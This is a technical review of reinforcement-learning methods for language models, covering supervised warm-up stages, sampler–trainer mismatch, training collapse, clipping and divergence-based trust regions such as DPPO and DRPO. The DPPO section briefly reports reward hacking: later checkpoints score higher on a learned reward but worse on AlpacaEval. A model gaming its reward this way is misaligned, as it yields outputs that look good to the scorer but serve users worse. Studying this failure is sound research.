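Standard fine-tuning cut pass@16 by 11 points, but after reinforcement learning that model's pass@16 was higher than the pretrained model's had been. DFT beat standard fine-tuning on both measures before reinforcement learning but did worse on both afterwards, so pass@16 does not fully predict how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that DFT had left many token choices almost certain, which would leave reinforcement learning with few alternatives to try.

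Neither TailSFT nor PriFT compared its final models with models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model. Their results are evidence for a better kind of supervised stage, but they don't show whether skipping the stage would have been better still.

### When a supervised stage adds coverage

Demonstrations can also teach solutions that a model almost never finds by itself. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to answer questions by writing database queries. For training questions on which all 16 of the model's attempts failed, they gave the model the correct query and had it write reasoning that led there. They kept only reasoning that ended in a query with the right result. For easier questions, they used the model's own correct solutions.

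| Training | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| Supervised stage only | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Both | 74.3 | 81.9 |

The supervised stage widened the range of questions the model could solve, and reinforcement learning then made it more accurate on a single attempt. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, using both stages improved single-attempt accuracy by only about 10 of the 1,534 test questions, but improved pass@16 by about 73. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so "reinforcement learning alone" means without an additional supervised stage.

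The content of the demonstrations may matter more than the decision to use them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 8.7% to 2.5%. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned the same model on 46,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and reached 33.6%. Their training settings also differed, but the gap is so large that a general verdict on supervised training would be misleading.

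Demonstrations can also leave gaps that reinforcement learning does not fill. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model in simulated consultations, where it had to decide which questions to ask before choosing a treatment. When the supervised data lacked good examples of how to handle a rare, high-risk case, reinforcement learning did not reliably teach the model to handle it, even though the model could still sample the missing action. A rare case contributes little to the average reward, so training can raise that average without improving how the model handles the case. The simulations make it possible to measure such failures exactly, but not to tell how often they would occur in a real clinic.

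### Interleaving the two stages

Some methods mix the two stages. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRAPO, which gives the model part of an expert's solution only when it struggles. For each problem, the model first makes four attempts without help. If fewer than half succeed, the next two attempts begin with the first 20% of the expert's solution. Depending on the success rate so far, one further attempt can start from 50% of the solution and another from 100%. The model learns the expert's portion by imitation and its own continuation by reinforcement learning.

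Ordinary imitation works badly in this mixture because its gradient is proportional to 1/p, where p is the model's probability for the expert's token. TRAPO replaces this weight with 1/max(p, 0.1), so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 10 instead of 1,000. Su and colleagues call the tokens with p of at least 0.1 the trust region. Unlike a step limit, the capped weight limits the influence of unlikely tokens without measuring how far an update moves the policy.

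The cap also changes what the model eventually learns. If the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the best policy under TRAPO's imitation loss gives them 0.63, 0.37 and 0. It drops the expert's least likely token and rescales the other two probabilities.

In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, partial solutions alone raised the average score from GRPO's 50.4 to 52.7. Adding ordinary imitation lowered it to 32.3, while adding capped imitation raised it to 56.6. These results are strong evidence that a method mixing imitation with reinforcement learning needs some protection from the large gradients of unlikely tokens. They do not establish that mixing is better than training in sequence, because that depends on how good the two-stage baseline is.

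Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened such baselines in several earlier studies. Training programs often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients. When DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory, a bug discarded the gradients from every part except the first. A second bug, in the program OpenRLHF, weighted tokens incorrectly when responses differed in length. Fixing both bugs raised a supervised model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

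Su and colleagues did not test TRAPO. But they trained their supervised baselines with OpenRLHF, and they and the TRAPO team started from the same model and used largely the same data, so comparing the two teams' averages on five shared benchmarks is informative.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Su and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.4 | – |
| Supervised only | 50.3 | 57.1 |
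| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 54.3 | 62.5 |
| TRAPO | 56.6 | – |

The corrected supervised model slightly outscores TRAPO even before reinforcement learning. The larger bug occurs only in some DeepSpeed configurations and may not have affected Su and colleagues' experiments. Differences in prompts and settings could also explain part of the gap. Still, TRAPO's 2.3-point lead over its own two-stage baseline is no longer good evidence that interleaving is better. TRAPO did use less computing time, 712 GPU-hours compared with the baseline's 1,176.

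The case for a separate supervised stage was much stronger with Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. After supervised training, reinforcement learning began with a success rate of about 60%. Two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran began near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. The two-stage recipe reached a final score of 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best of five mixed methods. The mixed methods used expert solutions, but most of their attempts came from a model that could rarely solve the problems. Weak results are expected in that case, because few attempts earn a reward.

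### The comparison that would settle the amount

A decisive experiment would start from one pretrained model and vary the number of demonstrations from the same source, for example 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Every version would then be trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, prompts and reward. Bansal and colleagues come closest, with none, one or about 23 solutions per problem, but they trained each version to convergence rather than on an equal budget.

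Each version should have its own tuned learning rate and the same total compute, including the compute used to produce the demonstrations. At each amount of supervision, one version should use ordinary imitation and another a method such as TailSFT, to separate the effect of more supervision from the effect of narrowing. The results should include every random seed, since a supervised start may be worthwhile just because it prevents failed runs.

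They should also group the results by how often the pretrained model solved each problem. If demonstrations help only on problems it almost never solved, developers could collect them just for those problems, much as Kakkar and colleagues did. If demonstrations help equally on problems the model already solves in half its attempts, sparse rewards cannot be the main reason they help.

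## Whether limiting updates prevents training collapse

A training run can improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains. The main practical argument for limiting the size of each update is that it prevents this collapse. Experiments with language models support this argument in several settings, but researchers have also traced many collapses to a numerical fault that developers can fix directly.

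### How fresh samples become off-policy

The policy that wrote a response can differ from the policy in training for two reasons. One is the training–inference mismatch described earlier. The other is that the weights may have changed since the sampler wrote the response, which makes the sample stale. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two effects by writing the importance ratio as a product:

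current / sampler = (old / sampler) × (current / old).

"Sampler" is the token's probability in the sampling software, "old" is its probability in the training software with the same weights, and "current" is its probability in the training software now. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.44, the mismatch factor (old/sampler) is 0.8, the staleness factor (current/old) is 1.1, and the full ratio (current/sampler) is 0.88. With only one gradient step per batch, the staleness factor is always 1 but the mismatch factor is still 0.8, so training designed to be on-policy is slightly off-policy.

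Staleness comes from choices developers make for speed. The time to sample a batch depends on its longest response, and extra hardware does little to shorten that time. Developers therefore sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches, and take one gradient step on each, so the later mini-batches are staler. In asynchronous systems, which keep sampling while the model trains, several versions of the model may generate parts of the same response.

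The mismatch between the sampling and training software is tiny for most tokens, but it adds up over a long response. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, sampled answers to 2,048 mathematics problems and recomputed the token probabilities with the training software. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.00064 nats per token. That comes to about 6 nats over 10,000 tokens, so the two programs can assign very different probabilities to the same response.

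### A test made of solvable problems

When a model stops improving on an ordinary benchmark, the algorithm may be faulty or the remaining problems may be too hard. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a test that rules out the second explanation in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They sampled 40 responses to each problem in the MATH dataset from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model can already solve every one of these problems some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring the model's training accuracy close to 100%.

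The same researchers used this test in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* to check whether training needs a limit on update size when the learning rate is already very low. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems and was used for four gradient steps. They trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds coarsely, to expose any instability.

| Method | Step limit | Result |
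|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with importance ratios | None | Collapsed |
| The same, with ratios capped at 3 (CISPO) | None | Collapsed early |
| MiniRL | Clipping, centred on recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| MiniRL, with ratios capped at 3 | Clipping, centred on recomputed probabilities | Collapsed early |
| Divergence mask, KL or TV version | Centred on the sampler's probabilities | Stable, with near-perfect accuracy |

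The divergence mask removes a token's gradient when the estimated distance from the sampler's distribution is too large. The researchers also ran GRPO with clipping centred on the sampler's probabilities, and they do not list it among the methods that collapsed.

In the failed runs, the mismatch kept growing until the reward collapsed. The low learning rate kept each update small but did not stop this growth. Capping the ratios made matters worse, possibly because the cap mostly affects unlikely tokens and so weakens what the model learns from them.

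### Where to centre the limit

Much open-source training software recomputes the old probabilities with the training program and clips only the staleness factor. MiniRL, a deliberately simple algorithm from Zheng and colleagues, does the same but weights each token by the full ratio.

A limit on the recomputed ratio ignores any mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the training software's. Both probabilities in this ratio come from the training software, so it is 1 at the start of each batch however large the mismatch is. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.9, the training software gives it 0.3 with the same weights, and an update lowers that to 0.25. The recomputed ratio is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83, which is inside the usual clipping interval, so a penalised token keeps its gradient. The full ratio is 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28, and clipping based on it would have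 removed the gradient.

The researchers moved the centre of the stable KL mask from the sampler's probabilities to the recomputed ones. The mismatch then grew and training collapsed. Since they changed nothing else, this is better evidence that the centre matters than the failure of MiniRL, which also differs from the mask in other ways. Using the sampler's probabilities also avoids an extra pass through the model, which saves about a quarter of the training compute.

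### The few updates that did the damage

The researchers next looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They started from the policy gradient with no limit and removed a token's gradient only when its response had a negative advantage and

sampler's probability − current probability ≥ δ.

Training was stable with δ = 0.5 but collapsed with δ = 0.8. It also collapsed with δ = 0.5 when it used recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's.

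The successful mask does not affect most tokens. A probability can't fall by more than its own value, so the mask affects only tokens that had a probability of at least 0.5 under the sampler. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the mask removes its gradient. If it falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the token keeps its gradient, although PPO would clip it because the ratio is 0.1. Raising δ to 0.8 preserves the gradient when the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

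Updates beyond the 0.5 threshold made up at most 0.5% of the total, or up to 5,000 tokens in a batch of a million. Their share rose as the reward became more erratic, but a growing mismatch could have caused both. Masking these updates was enough to keep the run stable, which is much stronger evidence that they contribute to collapse. The failure of the recomputed version suggests that much of the dangerous gap came from the mismatch rather than the optimiser's own steps.

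A wrong response usually contains many correct steps, and a negative advantage penalises all of them. The researchers suggest that lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the model can damage its existing knowledge.

A limit centred on the sampler's probabilities did not always prevent collapse in the larger runs, which took eight gradient steps per batch. GRPO with this kind of clipping collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. CISPO collapsed suddenly on the base version of the same model.

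### Clipping without correction, and correction without clipping

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang and colleagues asked which part of GRPO keeps it stable. The ratio r has two functions in the gradient for each token:

c × A × r × ∇ log π.

The factor c is 0 if clipping removes the token and 1 otherwise, so the ratio determines which tokens contribute to the gradient. The ratio also multiplies the gradient to correct for staleness. The team removed one of these two roles at a time while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 5 + 7.

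With two gradient steps per batch, removing the clipping while keeping the multiplier made training unstable within 300 training steps, whereas setting the multiplier to 1 while keeping the clipping barely changed the results. The multiplier was also unnecessary in DAPO, in Dr. GRPO and in GSPO, which uses one ratio for a whole response.

The team then took only one gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect. The reward rose at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, while the policy moved far from the reference model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also deteriorated sharply late in its run.

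GRPO was stable over 800 steps when the team took 16 gradient steps per batch. Its samples were much staler than in the collapsed run, but clipping could take effect. Changing the number of gradient steps per batch also changes the batch or mini-batch size, so the runs differ in more than one way. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that fresh samples are enough to keep training stable.

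A small reference penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse. The reward still fell to zero at around step 900, so the penalty delayed the collapse at most slightly. Zhang and colleagues tried no other coefficient in this setting. A stronger penalty did stabilise training with the GPG-style loss, which otherwise collapsed after 120 to 180 steps.

Zheng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this account. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one gradient step per batch, and the most stable method was a plain policy gradient with importance ratios, in which clipping never took effect. When they removed the ratios, training quickly collapsed. They had deliberately made the test severe by sampling with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit numbers.

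The two teams removed different corrections. Zhang and colleagues calculated their ratio from two sets of probabilities from the training software, so it corrects only for staleness. With one gradient step per batch, Zheng and colleagues' ratio corrects only for the mismatch. The on-policy GRPO run on Countdown had no correction for the mismatch, and neither did the version that collapsed in the larger experiment. The Countdown run may have failed for that reason rather than because its steps were too large.

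Dr. GRPO is another exception. On Countdown, its final reward after 300 steps was 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small difference to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates, which are smaller because it does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 in Dr. GRPO and about 2.6 in GRPO. If four succeed, each has an advantage of 0.5 in Dr. GRPO and about 1 in GRPO. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to groups with very few successes or failures. This result is good reason to doubt that every algorithm needs clipping, but the run was short, and the on-policy collapses happened after more than 300 steps.

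### A gate based on likelihood

Zhang and colleagues propose a limit that works even when every ratio is 1. Their method averages the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under the current policy. If the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86, the method drops the whole response from the update. For example, it drops a response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 (an average of −0.11) but keeps one whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8 (an average of −0.22).

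The reason for the gate is a formula for the smallest KL that a change to one probability can cause. If an update changes a token's probability from p to p + d, and d is small, the KL is at least about

d² / (2p(1 − p)).

Changing a token's probability p by 0.005 causes a KL of at least 0.00005 nats when p is 0.5, and at least 25 times as much when p is 0.99. This minimum is also large when p is close to zero, but the model rarely samples responses full of such tokens. Gating unlikely responses as well made almost no difference to the reward.

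The formula does not show that training will change near-certain tokens by that much, since their raw gradients are small. The team suggests that the optimiser, Adam, makes up for this because it rescales gradients. The stronger evidence comes from variations on the gate:

- Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps.
- Dropping only the likely responses with positive advantages also led to collapse.
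- Applying the gate only some of the time failed too, and it failed sooner when the gate applied less often.

With the full gate, training with one gradient step per batch stayed stable for 800 steps. The need to drop penalised responses agrees with the minimal mask result, although the models and tasks differed. In both cases, the updates that risked destabilising training lowered the probability of text that was likely under the model.

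The gate is much less selective than the minimal mask. On Countdown, it removed 24.7% of all tokens. About half of the removed tokens had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing, 45% came from penalised responses, and 6% came from rewarded ones. The gate therefore removed about 11% of all tokens from penalised responses, whereas the minimal mask targeted at most 0.5% of all tokens.

The same threshold worked for both models and both tasks, but neither model had more than 3 billion parameters. A looser threshold led to early collapse, and a tighter one kept the reward low before training became unstable.

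The 18% saving in training time mentioned earlier is relative to software that recomputes the old probabilities. The saving would be smaller relative to software that reuses the sampler's values.

### Higher precision

If the mismatch causes the collapse, developers can try to remove it instead of limiting its effects. Qi and colleagues tried to do this by switching the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number above 1 is about 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0078 in BF16, so FP16 is eight times as precise. However, its largest value is only about 65,000, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16.

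Pretraining benefits from a number format with a wide range. By the time reinforcement learning starts, pretraining has settled the size of the model's weights and internal values, so precision matters more than range. Very small gradients can still round to zero in FP16. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number.

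In the test with 1,460 problems, GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% accuracy in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding a capped correction for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. A version that discarded whole responses with a ratio above 3 stayed stable and reached 95%, although it learned slowly.

In FP16, a plain policy gradient with an importance ratio and no clipping reached about 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Training a 30-billion-parameter model was also more stable in FP16. On a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, GRPO became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but continued smoothly in FP16.

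These results weaken the later claim in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a trust region is essential. Both sets of experiments used the same model and problems and took four gradient steps per batch, so both trained on stale samples. Without a step limit, training collapsed in BF16 and succeeded in FP16. The two runs also differed in that the BF16 run used a ratio for each token and the FP16 run used one for the whole response. Even so, the mismatch between sampler and trainer appears to have been the main danger in this test, and the step limit kept it under control. The VeXact experiment described earlier supports this, since an exact match between sampler and trainer made REINFORCE stable without clipping.

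Increasing precision also has drawbacks. Training in BF16 was also stable when the sampler used 32-bit numbers, but this made sampling almost three times slower. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's limited range could cause trouble in extremely large models, and developers who use 8-bit sampling for speed bring back a large mismatch. Li and colleagues consider some mismatch inevitable, which is a reason to limit updates even where better precision removes most of the mismatch.

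Developers can at least monitor the mismatch, which grew before every collapse that Qi and colleagues observed. Eventually, even with identical weights, one program gave some tokens probabilities close to 1 while the other gave them probabilities close to 0.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports failures in two-layer transformers trained to transform short sequences, with a reward only if the whole output was correct. On seven-token sequences, GRPO's error was 14.5% with a KL penalty that pulled the policy back towards the version that had generated the batch. It rose to 66.6% when the penalty was removed and clipping was kept. Mismatch probably does not explain these failures, because the models are small enough to run without special sampling software. The results suggest that clipping alone can be too weak under sparse rewards. But these networks started from random weights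 and failed to learn, which is different from a pretrained model losing an ability.

### Replaying the choice of experts

The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the two programs then use different parts of the model.

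Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B selected different experts in training than in sampling. For 94% of tokens, the selection differed in at least one layer. The KL between training and sampling was about 0.0015 nats per token, more than twice that of a model without experts. Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the routers select in sampling and uses the same ones in training. This halved the KL, bringing it close to that of the model without experts.

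Other teams disagree about how much replay helps. In tests of the training system *Relax* (2026) on Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without it. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from replay with one gradient step per batch, and it did not rescue their run without importance ratios. They think Ma and colleagues may have seen positive results because their runs were shorter, at most 180 steps, and their mismatch was milder.

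Replay mattered much more with stale samples. When Zheng and colleagues took two or four gradient steps per batch, training collapsed early unless they used both replay and clipping. Runs with replay alone failed, which is the best evidence that clipping helps in a large model. The model had 30 billion parameters, and each gradient step used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each.

The stable runs used MiniRL's clipping, which is centred on recomputed probabilities. The same clipping failed in the 1.5-billion-parameter test. Centring clipping on the sampler's probabilities is therefore probably safer, but not necessary in every system.

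Replay also changes what the model learns, because it trains the experts that the router chose earlier, which may not be the ones it would choose now. With two gradient steps per batch, Zheng and colleagues got better results by replaying the training software's own earlier choices, which leaves the first step unaffected. With four or eight steps, replaying the sampler's choices worked better. *PR2* (2026) addresses this mismatch between earlier and current choices and derives a bound that links the age of the replayed choices to the error in the gradient.

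### ScaleRL and long runs without clipping

The longest of these runs did not use clipping. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 7,100 steps. Their recipe, ScaleRL, has no reference penalty. Its loss, CISPO, comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and does not limit how far the policy moves.

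ScaleRL samples and trains at the same time, and the trainer can be up to eight steps ahead of the sampler. Both long runs remained stable, and a curve fitted to the first half of the 8-billion-parameter run closely predicted the second half. This is strong evidence that training doesn't always need a step limit, even when samples are stale.

However, the recipe has other protections. It computes the final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. This reduces the mismatch, and it raised the projected ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The recipe also interrupts very long responses, because these can make training unstable. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some other designs became unstable beyond that point. The 32-bit final layer does not fully explain the recipe's stability either, since Qi and colleagues cite earlier work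 in which it failed to prevent collapse.

The following runs had no active step limit.

| Run | Parameters | Gradient steps per batch | Responses per gradient step | Treatment of mismatch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, GRPO | 3 billion | 1 | 1,024 | None | Collapsed within 800 steps |
| Zhang, Dr. GRPO | 3 billion | 2 | 512 | None | Stable for 300 steps |
| Zheng, no ratios | 30 billion | 1 | 1,024 | None | Collapsed |
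| Zheng, with ratios | 30 billion | 1 | 1,024 | Ratio per token | Stable |
| Zheng, no clipping | 30 billion | 2 or 4 | 1,024 | Ratio per token, replay | Collapsed |
| *Rethinking*, policy gradient | 1.5 billion | 4 | 128 | Ratio per token | Collapsed |
| Qi, policy gradient | 1.5 billion | 4 | 128 | FP16, ratio per response | Stable |
| Khatri, ScaleRL | 8 billion | Up to 8 steps behind | 2,048 | 32-bit final layer, capped ratio | Stable for 7,400 steps |

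How a run handled the mismatch helps separate the stable runs from the others, while model size and the number of responses do not. Among the runs that did nothing about the mismatch, only Dr. GRPO stayed stable, and its test was the shortest. With fresh samples, correcting the mismatch was enough to keep training stable. With stale samples the results are mixed, so limiting updates is a sensible precaution.

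### Separating mismatch from step size

A single experiment could independently vary the mismatch between sampler and trainer, the staleness of the data, and the limit on updates. Half of the runs would use a sampler that matches the trainer exactly, and the other half would use an ordinary BF16 sampler. To vary staleness, each half would include runs with 1, 4 and 16 gradient steps per batch. For each number of steps, some runs would have no limit, some would use clipping centred on recomputed probabilities, and some would use clipping centred on the sampler's probabilities.

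The number of responses per gradient step and the total number of gradient steps should be the same across versions. Each version should also have its own tuned learning rate, and the developers should report the KL of every update, because a low learning rate can keep updates small even without an explicit limit.

Runs with an exact sampler and no limit would be the most informative. If they collapsed even with fresh samples, the steps would be too large, and on-policy training would need a limit such as the likelihood gate. If they collapsed only with 16 gradient steps per batch, the limit would mainly protect against stale samples. If they never collapsed, most of the benefit of step limits in the earlier experiments probably came from controlling the mismatch.

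The runs should last several thousand steps, since a 300-step test would have missed the on-policy collapses on Countdown. With three random seeds, the 18 combinations require 54 runs. Running each for 5,000 steps would take at least 1.35 million GPU-hours at the 5 to 6 GPU-hours per gradient step that Zheng and colleagues report for their 30-billion-parameter model. That is more than three times the compute of the entire ScaleRL study, so the experiment would have to start with a small model and repeat only the most informative combinations at scale.

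## How the size of an update should be measured

The collapse experiments are evidence for limiting updates, at least when samples are stale, but they do not show what the limit should measure. PPO and GRPO limit the importance ratio of each sampled token. Newer methods limit how much probability moves, or measure the change over a whole response or over the text written so far.

### A rare token and a common one

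*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes the case against the ratio with two changes in probability.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Importance ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |

Suppose the rare token appeared in a rewarded response and the common token in a penalised one. The next gradient step would then push each token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO removes the rare token's gradient and keeps the common token's, although the common token's probability has changed 19 times as much.

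Rounding makes the ratio even less reliable for rare tokens. If the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training software, using the same weights, gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update. PPO would then clip the token if its advantage were positive, although the two probabilities differ by only 0.00003.

To see which tokens clipping affects, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and listed the 50 tokens clipped most often. The list includes digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they consider essential to reasoning, but it also includes "the" and the comma. Because the list ranks tokens by count, any common token would rank high even if clipping were no more likely to affect it than other tokens.

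A second, more convincing experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and switched off ratio clipping only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, so clipping had been holding back useful updates to unlikely tokens.

### Raising the upper limit

DAPO introduced the simplest remedy, Clip-Higher, which raises the top of the clipping interval from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the bottom at 0.8. If clipping held exactly, the rare token would need 19 updates instead of 26 to get from 0.0001 to 0.01. Clip-Higher makes little difference to either case, because a ratio of 100 is still far outside the interval and the common token keeps its gradient.

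Clip-Higher makes the clipping interval for the probability ratio roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. For comparison, limiting the logarithm of the ratio to between −0.23 and 0.23 gives an interval from 0.79 to 1.26. Because of this symmetry, Cai and colleagues, in their generalised PPO work, interpret Clip-Higher as replacing a one-sample estimate of total variation (TV) with a one-sample estimate of KL divergence.

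The experiment on unlikely tokens casts doubt on the usual reason for raising only the upper limit. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's entropy high, so it still spread its probability over many tokens, but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning considerably, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. Penalising unlikely tokens in bad responses therefore seems to matter at least as much as promoting them in good ones.

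### DPPO's divergence mask

The same researchers propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the divergence mask that stayed stable in the collapse experiments. It removes a token's gradient only if the divergence between the sampler's distribution and the current one exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. With a TV threshold of 0.15, DPPO removes the common token's gradient but keeps the rare token's.

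Computing the exact TV would require every token's probability at every position, so DPPO approximates it. The binary version treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else, so the TV is the change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K version stores the 20 most likely tokens, adds the sampled one if it is missing, and combines the rest into a single category.

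The binary version can miss a change that does not involve the sampled token. In the earlier example, where the probabilities changed from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the binary TV is zero if the first token is sampled, while the top-K TV is 0.2, which is correct. Neither approximation can exceed the true divergence. In one training run, the 20 most likely tokens had 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the top-K error was tiny. Yet training with the binary version worked about as well, which suggests that the changes it misses rarely matter.

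Experiments in five large configurations compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO plus Clip-Higher. Four used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the fifth used an 8-billion-parameter model. All the models were trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO in every configuration. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO beat both baselines even when they replayed the sampler's choice of experts and it did not.

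These results are weaker evidence for controlling common tokens more tightly. Four of the five configurations used a TV threshold of 0.2, which would not have masked the common token's fall of 0.19. A ratio above 0.8 already keeps any fall in probability below 0.2, so the TV mask was almost never stricter than the clipping it replaced. Its advantage over GRPO in those runs must have come almost entirely from loosening the limit on unlikely tokens.

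DPPO's KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, also beat GRPO. It would have masked the common token, whose KL is about 0.18 nats. But in a separate test, TV thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 gave comparable results, so tighter control of common tokens made little difference there. Very large falls can still cause a collapse, as the minimal mask described earlier shows.

Keeping the rare token's gradient also has a drawback, because the importance ratio still multiplies that gradient by 100. In the large runs, the researchers capped this multiplier at 5 for every method.

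### DPPO with a learned reward

Most tests of these methods use answers that a program can check. The DPPO paper also reports training two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, on open-ended requests scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On both, DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final reward.

They then evaluated the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judge compares each response with one from a baseline model. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

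| Model | Length-controlled wins (%) | All wins (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

These scores come from step 150. By step 450, DPPO's learned reward had risen from 51 to 70 and GRPO's from 37 to 45, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. Measuring each update better helps the policy earn more of its training reward, but does not make that reward a better guide to quality.

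### A penalty that pulls back

A mask can stop a token from moving further away, but it cannot bring the token back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's mask with a smooth penalty and call the result DRPO. For each token, the objective is

r × A − |A| / (2δ) × μ × (r − 1)²,

where r is the importance ratio, A the advantage, μ the token's old probability and δ the threshold. The penalty changes the token's policy gradient by a factor of

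1 − s × |π − μ| / δ,

where π is the current probability, and s is 1 if the update moves the token further from its old probability and −1 if it moves the token back.

With δ = 0.15, the rare token's factor is 1 − 0.0099/0.15, or about 0.93, so it keeps nearly all of its gradient. The common token's factor is 1 − 0.19/0.15, or about −0.27. Because this factor is negative, the update raises the token's probability even though its advantage is negative. The factor reaches zero and the update stops when the probability is 0.84, which is 0.15 below the token's starting probability.

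The penalty must include the old probability μ. An earlier method, SPO, uses the same penalty without μ, so its factor depends on the ratio. With a range of 0.2, SPO's factor is 0.04 for the common token and −494 for the rare one. Rare tokens occur often enough to matter. Tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those Yao and colleagues sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

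An ordinary sampled KL or TV penalty worked less well than DRPO's penalty. A sampled KL penalty produces a gradient factor that depends only on the ratio, which brings back the original problem. A sampled TV penalty produces a factor with only two possible values, one for tokens moving away and one for tokens moving back, regardless of how far they have moved. As with the KL estimators discussed earlier, a penalty's gradient matters more than the quantity it estimates.

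Yao and colleagues compared DRPO with GRPO, SPO, DPPO and training without a limit. They used four models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and trained one of them in three combinations of number formats, for a total of six settings. The task was again mathematics, with tests from the two AIME competitions. DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six settings. Training without a limit did well in some settings but lowered accuracy in three, including from 25% to 17% with the 4-billion-parameter model.

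Applying DRPO's penalty only outside DPPO's trust region worked about as well as applying it everywhere. This suggests that most of DRPO's advantage over DPPO comes from pulling back tokens that have left the region, much as Truly PPO improved on PPO by pulling the policy back.

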